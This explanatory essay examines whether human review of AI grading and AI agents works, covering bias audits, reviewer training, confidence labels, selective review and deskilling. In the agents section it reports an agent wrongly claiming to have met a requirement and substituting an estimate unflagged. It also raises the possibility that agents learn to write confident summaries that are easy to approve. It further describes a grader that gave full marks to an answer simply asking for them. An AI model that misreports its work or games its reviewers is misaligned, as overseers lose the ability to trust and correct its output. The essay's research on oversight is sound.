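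| Paired test | The AI's output for identical work under different names or descriptions | Bias that the writing itself triggers | A teacher on a small scale, a district or vendor properly |
| Blind second marking | The first marks and those of a teacher who sees neither the name nor the first mark | Bias that the second teacher shares | Two teachers for a few papers, a department or district for enough to measure bias |

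An aggregate audit needs thousands of marks and information about the students, which a district usually has but a class teacher doesn't. The Learning Agency, for example, used about 5,200 essays to look for bias in ChatGPT's scores. An audit works best with human marks for comparison. Researchers at the testing company ETS compared GPT-4o's essay scores with human ones and found that it penalised Asian American students, according to The Hechinger Report. Those students still had the highest average score, so from GPT-4o's scores alone they would have seemed to be doing well. One possible cause is that GPT-4o gave only three perfect scores where people had given 732, which would most lower the scores of a group with many excellent essays.

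A paired test avoids the problem of real differences between students, because both copies of the essay are the same. The educator Leon Furze describes a small version in *Racist, Robotic, and Random*, in which a language model consistently favoured some names over others when marking. Any teacher with a chatbot could try this, but one pair of marks isn't enough to show bias, because a model's marks can vary between attempts. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models mark 180 graduate reports three times each, and the rankings differed noticeably from one attempt to the next. One model's marks also shifted when earlier marking stayed in the same chat.

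The teacher should therefore start a new chat for every mark and repeat the test many times. If an AI's marks for the same essay vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, she would need about 45 marks under each name for a good chance of detecting a bias of 0.3, and that would test only one essay. A vendor could automate thousands of these comparisons, and it knows what student information its product passes to the model. Most companies don't disclose this, according to Tan and colleagues. But changing the name won't reveal whether a grader marks down phrases common among second-language writers, because both copies contain them.

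Blind second marking can find that kind of bias if the second teacher doesn't share it. It also needs fewer papers than a simple comparison of averages, because it compares two marks for the same work, which removes most of the variation between students. If the AI's marks and the blind marks differ with a standard deviation of 0.6, about 140 papers would give the same four-in-five chance of detecting a 0.3-point bias as 390 papers did when comparing averages. At six minutes each, that is 14 hours of marking, which a large department could share. The department could also compare its reviewers' final marks with the blind ones to find out whether review had reduced or increased the bias.

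A class teacher can do more to prevent bias than to measure it, for example by removing names before the AI marks anything. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she avoids giving it context about particular students. She gives it her rubric and a specific goal, such as moving from three sentences to five. A rubric may also help with the teacher's own bias. NCTQ, an organisation that studies teacher quality, reports that teachers in the American experiment on writing samples gave the Black and the white child virtually identical ratings when they had clearly defined criteria.

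Even a district may have too few students in a small group to detect bias. If 20 of its 2,000 students are deaf, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22, so a bias of 0.3 could again be mistaken for chance. A state could combine results from many districts, and a vendor could run a paired test with as many copies as it liked. Both would be forms of institutional oversight that a teacher's review of those 20 students' essays could not replace.

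## Do training, time and interface design make review reliable?

A teacher who reads one essay at a time can't be expected to find a bias that shows only across hundreds. But teachers and doctors also miss many plain mistakes, even though the evidence is in front of them. People who want to keep human reviewers propose training them, giving them more time or redesigning their screens. These remedies mostly aim to help reviewers know enough to recognise an error and stay attentive enough to look for it, which are two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer.

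A useful remedy has to help the teacher tell right marks from wrong ones. If it only made her more suspicious, she would also change more correct marks to wrong ones.

### Training

The simplest kind of training is a text to read. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment in which 19 final-year students at Estonian schools spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well. Another 17 students read only a short general description. Both groups then tried to solve eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Four of the answers were wrong.

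Across both groups, the students adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The rate was 48.7% for those who had read the full text and 55.9% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The text had a clearer effect on how they treated correct answers. Those who had read it rejected 36.8% of them, compared with 19.1% in the other group. Over the eight puzzles, reading the text led the average student to adopt about 0.3 fewer wrong answers and reject about 0.7 more correct ones.

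The first of these results is very imprecise because the study had only 36 students. On the reported figures, the text might have cut the rate at which students adopted wrong answers by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by as much as 13. Puppart and Aru also cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

The students rejected 69 wrong answers but then solved the puzzle in only 22 of those cases (32%), when guessing among the four options would have given 25%. A teacher usually knows her subject far better than that, but she too has to correct a 5 that looks odd, not just notice it.

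A longer and more practical lesson had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The students predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it on a language model, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, they worked with an AI on six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out something important.

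The 76 students who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the 40 students who hadn't. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They accepted good prompts nearly as often (74% compared with 79%), and their judgements of the AI's answers matched the quality of the prompt more closely. The workshop may therefore have made them more selective and not just more wary, although the difference between its effects on good and poor prompts could be due to chance.

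Clerc and colleagues couldn't assign students to the workshop at random. Whole classes attended or didn't depending on the timetable, and 27 students who attended missed the test. Nobody checked whether the habits lasted beyond two days. Practice may explain why the workshop did better than the text, but the two studies also measured different things in students of different ages.

Trials with professionals don't show how much training improves review, because the researchers trained every participant. All 44 doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour course, and flawed AI advice still lowered their scores, though doctors without the course might have done worse. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports another trial, of 58 doctors with the same amount of training. Those who used GPT-4o scored 71%, and those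 who used conventional online resources scored 43%. Because both groups were trained, this difference shows the effect of using GPT-4o rather than the effect of training.

No trial seems to have trained some teachers and not others, then counted how many wrong marks each group catches and how many right marks it changes to wrong ones. Goulas and colleagues recommended training in bias and error patterns after their Greek grading experiment, but they didn't test any. A school with 60 teachers would spend 120 hours of staff time on a two-hour workshop and 1,200 on a 20-hour course, so it has good reason to want results from such a trial first.

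### How long careful review takes

The teacher in the earlier example needs six minutes to mark a paper by herself, or 15 hours for 150. Suppose each paper is a 500-word essay, and an AI proposes a mark and writes a 100-word comment for each. If she reads 250 words a minute, she needs two minutes to read the essay and 24 seconds to read the comment.

| Review time per essay | Total for 150 | Time saved | What she can do |
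|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1¼ hours | 13¾ hours | Read a quarter of the essay |
| 1 minute | 2½ hours | 12½ hours | Read half of the essay |
| 2 minutes | 5 hours | 10 hours | Read the essay once and do nothing else |
| 3½ minutes | 8¾ hours | 6¼ hours | Read the essay and the comment, with about a minute to check the rubric and decide |
| 6 minutes | 15 hours | None | Work as carefully as she would alone |

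Maeve's *AI Grading for Teachers*, a guide from an AI company, cites a Gallup report on American public schools in 2024–25, in which teachers who used AI every week saved an average of 5.9 hours a week. That figure covers all uses of AI, not just marking. But a teacher with 150 essays who saved all 5.9 hours on marking would still have just over three and a half minutes for each. Teachers can therefore review carefully and still save a worthwhile amount of time, provided the school expects them to save about six hours rather than twelve.

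The result depends heavily on how fast she marks without the AI. The AI can do most of the writing for her, but she still has to do all the reading. If she normally takes four minutes, or 10 hours in all, reviewing at three and a half minutes saves her only an hour and a quarter.

Schools will also want speed. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot with 19 teachers in Washington State. One 11th-grade English teacher usually took two to three weeks to return writing, and her students "loved the prospect" of getting a grade and feedback quickly. A teacher in that position will find it hard to hold back the AI's finished marks while she rereads everything.

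Some checks needn't take any of her time. Another teacher in the pilot had set an assessment worth 10 points, and the AI marked some students out of 20. A few lines of ordinary software could catch that. Another complaint was that the AI deducted points for things that weren't in the rubric. Software would have more trouble catching this, so it is a better use of a teacher's attention.

There is little evidence that extra time makes reviewers more accurate. In Puppart and Aru's study, students accepted fewer wrong answers when they spent longer on them, but those who spent longer on correct answers rejected more of those. The Greek teachers' task needed only seconds, so lack of time is unlikely to explain the error they left uncorrected. A teacher cannot review an essay well in 30 seconds, but one who has three and a half minutes may still not use the time to form her own view.

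### Marking before seeing the AI's mark

One way to make a teacher form her own view is to hide the AI's mark until she has recorded hers. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a semester-long randomised trial in a university course that used a version of this. Teaching assistants in the AI group received draft feedback only after they had finished grading, so the draft could influence their comments but not the mark. The trial tested how the drafts affected the feedback, so it doesn't show whether this order makes marks more accurate.

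People who commit to a view first can still use good advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, then ranked them again with access to an AI chatbot. Their rankings were more accurate with the AI.

A teacher who marks all 150 essays before seeing the AI's marks saves no time. She could mark 15 blind, which takes an hour and a half, and review the other 135 at three and a half minutes each. That would save her about five and a half hours and show her how the AI's marks compare with her own, though the AI's marks could still influence hers on the other 135.

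### Explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer find the step where the AI went wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

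Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. The list of diagnoses gave no significant benefit. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% of the time if the accompanying explanation was correct, and 80% of the time if the explanation was wrong too.

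Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that explaining the AI's reasoning helps doctors identify and correct its errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a bare diagnosis. Part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI was right, but it disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format.

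A small study found that explanations can make teachers trust the AI more. In *Smarter Together*, Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) built TC-MAG, a grader for primary-school maths in Singapore, and tested it with 14 experienced teachers. Two of the researchers work for the education company that employed the teachers and provided the student answers. For each of 32 answers, a teacher could give her own mark or look at the AI's mark and then keep or change it. Half of the AI's marks came with a step-by-step account of the marking rules and how the AI had applied them, and half with a short summary. Each mark was also labelled as high or low confidence.

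| Explanation | AI's confidence label | Wrong marks the teachers changed | Right marks the teachers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | High | 57% | 5% |
| Step by step | Low | 62% | 14% |
| Summary | High | 64% | 13% |
| Summary | Low | 69% | 36% |

With the longer explanation, teachers left more wrong marks uncorrected but changed fewer right ones to wrong ones. Overall, this would make the marks more accurate. If the AI had 100 wrong marks in 1,000, the rates in the first row would leave 88 wrong after review, compared with 153 at the rates in the third. One teacher accepted a mark because the AI was using the correct rubric, "so it seems like its mark should be correct", but an AI can use the correct rubric and still give a wrong mark.

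These rates are rough, since they come from 14 people and cover only the marks the teachers chose to look at. The researchers balanced right and wrong marks, whereas a good grader's errors are much rarer. They also counted any change to a wrong mark as a success, even if the new mark was wrong too.

*How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered plan for a trial of about 1,500 teachers, much larger than the same team's Greek grading experiment. One group would mark without AI, a second would see an AI's suggested grade, and a third would see the same grade with some context and a one-sentence reason. Some of the suggestions would be wrong.

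The Greek experiment had no group that marked unprompted and no correct marks to review. The new trial was due to end in January 2026, but its registry entry lists no results and the team doesn't seem to have published any.

### Confidence labels and planted errors

Reviewers can use confidence labels to decide which outputs to check most carefully. The best evidence for these labels is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial in which warnings raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The 72 doctors, all trained in AI, could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a confidence score with a red, amber or green light. The confidence score was the average of scores from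 three language models from different families.

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The errors may also have been easier than usual for the method to catch, because the researchers had written them into ChatGPT's advice, and other models may spot an inserted error more easily than one they would have made themselves. A school that tried this would pay for several models to check every mark, but this would cost little compared with a teacher's time.

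The teachers who used TC-MAG paid attention to its confidence labels. With step-by-step explanations, they kept the AI's mark for 84% of the answers labelled high confidence and 48% of those labelled low. But when the label was low, they changed many more of the AI's right marks and only a few more of its wrong ones. Answers with low labels were probably also harder to mark, so the label may not be the only cause. Some teachers didn't trust the labels. One asked, "If your AI isn't 100% accurate, how is its confidence accurate?"

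A school can plant errors by changing a few of the AI's marks to wrong ones, without saying which, and seeing whether the teacher corrects them. This directly measures the share of errors she catches, which ordinary records can't do. Uma and colleagues suggest exercises in which teachers look for errors in AI marking, much as pilots practise for autopilot failures, but they didn't test whether these exercises make teachers more vigilant afterwards.

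Measuring a teacher's catch rate takes many planted errors. If she catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%, but reviewing 100 essays at three and a half minutes each takes nearly six hours. A department could pool its teachers' results, but that would show how well review works overall, not which teachers need help. The software must also restore the original mark whenever a teacher misses a planted error, or the student will get the wrong mark. A teacher who knows about the planted errors may start changing marks that were right, so the school should count these false overrides too.

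### Sending only the doubtful cases to a teacher

Selective review goes further than a label, because the system accepts the marks in which it has confidence and the teacher sees only the rest. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2027), in *CHiLLER*, a paper for a conference in February 2027, describe a system of this kind for university exams:

1. The teacher marks a batch of answers from the exam.
2. The system learns from most of those marks and uses the rest to adjust its confidence.
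3. For each remaining answer, it calculates a probability for every possible mark. It proposes the most probable mark, and that mark's probability is its confidence.
4. If its confidence is at least 50%, it accepts the mark. Otherwise, it sends the answer to the teacher.

The adjustment in the second step matters because language models are often too sure of themselves. The model first gives each possible mark a raw score, ℓ, and the system turns the scores into probabilities:

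probability of a mark = exp(ℓ / *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(ℓ / *T*) over all possible marks

A higher *T* brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. Suppose an answer is worth up to 2 marks, and the raw scores are −3 for no marks, −1 for one mark and −1.5 for two. With *T* = 1, the system gives one mark a probability of 57% and accepts it. With *T* = 2, the probability falls to 47%, so the system sends the answer to the teacher. The system chooses *T* by comparing its confidence with marks the teacher has already given, so that marks with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

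Raikote and colleagues tested this on 180 answers from a master's course in data mining. The system's mark differed from the teacher's on 46 of them, and by two or more marks on 12. The table shows the results at three thresholds; the last column is calculated from their reported accuracy figures.

| Confidence needed to accept a mark | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them | Wrong marks accepted unseen |
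|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 19 (11%) | 8 of 12 | 34 |
| 50% | 29 (16%) | 9 of 12 | 27 |
| 60% | 53 (29%) | 11 of 12 | 17 |

At the 50% threshold, the system sent the teacher 29 answers, 19 of which had wrong marks. A random 29 would have included about seven. Checking the answers the system selects is a much better use of her time than reading everything at the same speed. But even if she marked all 29 perfectly, 27 wrong marks would go through. Most would be out by a single mark, which is tolerable on a practice quiz but could matter at a grade boundary.

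The 16% also leaves out the answers the teacher marked at the start. The system used her marks on 796 of the exam's 976 answers to learn and to adjust its confidence, and was then tested on the other 180. Counting those 796, a person marks 825 of the 976 answers, or 85%. A smaller first batch might be enough, especially in a course with thousands of students, but this test doesn't show how small it can be.

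The screen could also be improved by hiding the system's proposed mark until the teacher has marked the answer herself. Currently, when the system sends her an answer, she sees the proposed mark and the words that most influenced it. Only about a third of those proposals were right, so they are more likely to anchor her on a wrong mark than to help. She has just 29 answers to read, so hiding the proposals would add almost no work.

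TC-MAG leaves the choice to the teacher. It uses six AI agents. The first extracts the relevant marking rules and the second writes a rubric. Two more mark the answer separately, a fifth settles their disagreements, and the last labels the result as high or low confidence. On 2,000 student answers, TC-MAG's marks exactly matched those a senior teacher had verified 98.4% of the time for one-mark questions and 84.0% for four-mark questions. For teachers doing their normal marking, the figures were 97.4% and 72.2%.

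A low-confidence label doesn't oblige teachers to re-mark an answer, so the teachers in the study still accepted about half of the low-confidence marks that came with step-by-step explanations. A school that wants a person to mark every doubtful answer would have to require it, as CHiLLER does.

### Why confident errors get through

Selective review relies on the AI having low confidence when it is wrong. It often does, but three of CHiLLER's 12 large errors had confidence high enough to skip review. Raising the threshold to 60% would have caught two of them, but it would also have sent the teacher nearly twice as many answers. An error made with 99% confidence would get past any threshold low enough to save the teacher a useful amount of work.

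Such errors are likely when the AI has misunderstood the task. The largest source of mistakes in TC-MAG, at 37%, was a rubric that gave marks to the wrong steps. The two marking agents use the same model and the same rubric, so their judgments are not very independent. When the rubric is wrong, both apply it and agree with each other, so nothing looks doubtful. Uma and colleagues note that the agent that settles disagreements can miss an error when both markers share a mistaken premise.

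The confidence adjustment can also go out of date. When Raikote and colleagues set *T* using earlier years of the course, the system was overconfident on the new exam. Students can also exploit the system. A version of the grader with too little training on the course gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that simply asked for them. Because its confidence was so high, the system would not have sent the answer to a teacher, who would have recognized the problem.

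The obvious safeguard is to have someone re-mark a random sample of the accepted answers. Suppose the system accepts 1,000 marks and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. A random sample of 50 answers has a 92% chance of including at least one error, so it would probably reveal the problem, but re-marking it would correct, on average, only two or three of the 50 wrong marks.

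## Does review hold up as AI grows more accurate and acts on its own?

In many of the experiments above, at least half of the AI's outputs were wrong, and the reviewers worked for a few hours at most. A school that buys an accurate AI grader will ask teachers to check its marks for years, and perhaps one mark in fifty will be wrong. The school may also give the AI whole jobs to carry out. Short experiments with many errors may be a poor guide to how well review works in either situation.

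### What happens to a teacher who stops marking

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases and takes away the practice they need to handle them. The paper is about operators in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Some steps of the argument apply better than others to a teacher who no longer marks essays.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. A school does much the same if its AI marks the ordinary essays and passes the doubtful ones to a teacher. She then has to judge an essay that takes the question in an unexpected direction, without having read the ordinary answers she would once have compared it with.

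Operators also lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge noted that people recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and that they build it up only by using it and seeing how well it works. A history teacher who teaches every day won't forget her history, but she could lose her sense of where a 5 ends and a 6 begins, because she uses it only when she marks. She will probably lose less of it if she reads each essay and decides on her own mark before approving the AI's, since reading only the AI's comment gives her no practice.

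An operator who isn't running the plant doesn't know what state it is in. Bainbridge described manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Marking gives a teacher a similar feel for her class, since by the tenth essay she may know that half the students have misread the question. But schools mostly lack the urgency that makes Bainbridge's examples alarming. A disputed mark can wait until the teacher has reread the essay, whereas a plant operator may have only minutes to use what he knows.

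The argument is probably strongest for new teachers. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A teacher who has marked essays for twenty years can rely on that experience for a while when she checks an AI grader's marks, but one who starts her career with the grader may never mark enough essays to judge whether it is right.

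Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. For a teacher, marking 15 essays in every 150 without seeing the AI's marks would serve the same purpose. Bainbridge also thought that the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. A school that bought an accurate grader to save time might therefore still have to invest heavily in training its teachers. Almost thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

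### Why people miss rare errors

Bainbridge also doubted that people could watch for rare faults. Citing experiments by Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

Those experiments are not a close match for marking. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments look for brief signals that disappear, while a radiologist's image stays in view until she moves on. An essay also stays in view until the teacher moves on.

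People also miss rare things in images that stay in view. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

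If teachers behave the same way, a district that tests them on a batch with half the marks wrong will overestimate the share of errors they catch in ordinary use. A teacher who caught 93% of the errors in the test might catch 70% when only one mark in a hundred is wrong.

The effect may be smaller for a teacher who marks every essay herself, because she does the same task whether the AI is right or wrong. It seems more likely to affect a teacher who skims the AI's marks for anything odd, since she is searching for something rare.

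The problem is also hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and telling people during those bursts whether they were right. A school could copy this by giving teachers a practice batch full of planted errors, with immediate feedback, before they start on the real marks.

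But the bursts also increased false alarms, so a teacher who caught more errors this way might spoil just as many extra right marks.

### Evidence that people lose skill

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

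In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers used past records and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed to the decline. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, though the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, saw several reasons to be cautious about concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other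 study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no significant loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

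| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The trial doesn't rule out some loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

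The Polish study also measured doctors' skill without AI while they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian study measured it after they had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. A teacher who reviews AI marks most weeks and occasionally marks by hand is more like the Polish doctors.

People who aren't experts may become less accurate too, but the evidence is mixed. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues at MIT (2025) followed 67 people who judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged four items alone and then discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone.

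Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items alone right afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

Participants' answers at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because the chatbot hadn't yet helped them that day. The accuracy of those answers fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, but this could be due to chance (the interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). The study is therefore stronger evidence that people failed to learn from the chatbot than that they lost a skill. It also had no group that did the sessions without AI, so tiredness or harder items could explain some of the decline.

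Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, did have such a group. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to solve 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then gave everyone three more to solve alone. Of the 585 people analyzed, those who had used GPT-5 solved 71% of the last three problems, and the others solved 77%.

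Within the AI group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. The experiment took about 15 minutes. It shows that AI help can quickly weaken people's performance on the next few problems, but it doesn't show that experts forget how to do their jobs.

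None of these studies tested teachers' marking. The Turkish trial followed teachers who had an AI tool for ten weeks, but measured their students' results. A comparable study would ask teachers to mark essays whose marks had already been agreed, before they started using an AI grader and again a year later, and compare them with teachers who had not used one. For now, the worry that AI grading weakens teachers' judgement is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from other kinds of work.

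### When the AI carries out a whole job

An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as opening files, searching the web and sending messages. Suppose a teacher asks one to mark 30 essays, choose students for a catch-up class and write to their parents. Early on, it opens last year's mark scheme by mistake. The table shows what she might see at each stage.

| Stage | What the agent asks her to approve | What she could notice |
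|---|---|---|
| Planning | A plan to use the department's mark scheme | Nothing, because the plan is correct |
| Opening files | Permission to read a document | The wrong year in the file name |
| Marking | 30 marks with comments | Little, because the comments fit the marks |
| Choosing students | A list of eight names | Little, because the names fit the marks |
| Writing to parents | Permission to send eight letters | Little, because the letters fit the list |

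The mistake is easiest to catch at the step that looks least important. By the time the teacher reaches the letters, which she can't take back, each piece of work is consistent with the one before it. To find the mistake then, she would have to compare an essay with this year's mark scheme or already know that a student on the list writes well.

She could approve every step, but Mitchell and colleagues warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to them. They also report that experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan to show what it will do. In the example, she would miss the mistake if she relied on the plan.

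Errors in real agents often follow this pattern. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together on questions or programming tasks. The original error typically came 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents seldom acted on it. Even when they changed course, they never fully removed the mistake. For example, they might choose a different next action but keep the false belief that had caused the problem.

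An AI did the labelling in this study, and no people took part in the runs. The researchers looked only at failures, so their figures don't measure how often agents go wrong. But the pattern suggests that an overseer who checks only the finished work will usually be checking long after the mistake was made.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether people could find such mistakes in the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web while displaying its plan, actions and screenshots. In the first of three small studies, 12 employees of a large technology company asked the agent to do several jobs, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

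Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three users noticed, and none of them went on to get the right answer.

The researchers then designed a display that listed each job's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Another 12 employees each judged eight finished jobs, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the other four.

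| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers they accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The study included only 12 people, so these differences are imprecise. But participants accepted nearly half the wrong answers even though they had about five minutes for each job and could check anything on the web. They might check less in everyday use.

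In the second study, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The new display may have encouraged this because it repeated the agent's own account, showing a green tick even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting a requirement. For the teacher, the line "I used the 2025 mark scheme" would be useful, but a tick beside "used the correct mark scheme" would make the problem worse.

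### Whether better AI makes up for weaker review

A more accurate AI can leave students better off even if their teachers become worse reviewers. For example, if a teacher's review leaves 40 wrong marks in 1,000, students would do better with an AI that gets only 20 wrong, even if nobody reviewed its marks.

This is a strong reply to Bainbridge where mistakes are small and independent, but a weaker one where the remaining mistakes are serious or all fall on the same few students. It is also weaker for agents, because a school may use better AI to attempt longer jobs. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent and go uncorrected, it will complete a 20-step job without a mistake about 67% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that rises to about 90%. But if the school then gives it 100-step jobs, the rate falls to about 61%, below the original 67%.

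Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that overseers will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also suspect that careless approvals could make the problem worse, because if developers train an agent on what users approve, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. This risk is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

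Another AI could do some of the checking. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent AI reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have reached 74% of the errors in the failed runs, compared with 33% for human review. They didn't rerun the jobs with either check in place, so these figures show where a checker might look, not how many failures it would prevent. The AI's advantage is still plausible, because a program can read the whole record of every job without getting tired.

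The checker needs its own information. If the first agent gives it last year's mark scheme, it will probably approve the same wrong marks, as happened when TC-MAG's two marking agents shared a faulty rubric. It would be better for the checker to get this year's scheme directly from the department.

Bainbridge asked who would notice if an alarm system stopped working, and a school with an AI checker has the same problem. However, a program is easier to test than a teacher. A school could run the checker overnight on 500 essays with planted errors and repeat the test after every update, while testing a teacher this way would take far too much of their time. But planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake somebody has already thought of, so teachers would still have to mark some ordinary essays themselves to find the others.

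## Does naming a reviewer make someone answerable?

Even if a school doubts that its teachers will catch many of a grading AI's errors, it might want a teacher's name beside every mark so that students and parents know whom to ask. The risk is that everyone will also blame that teacher when a mark is wrong.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people come to take the blame for failures of automated systems they had little control over. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

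One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, and the operators wrongly concluded from the readings that there was too much, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made a serious mistake, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

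Official standards can have the same effect as headlines. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and left two confused pilots to fly the aircraft. It crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Elish explains that under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, only the pilots could have failed. The vendor of a grading AI could make a similar defence if it instructs teachers to check every mark, which fits Green's claim that oversight policies shield the organisations behind a system.

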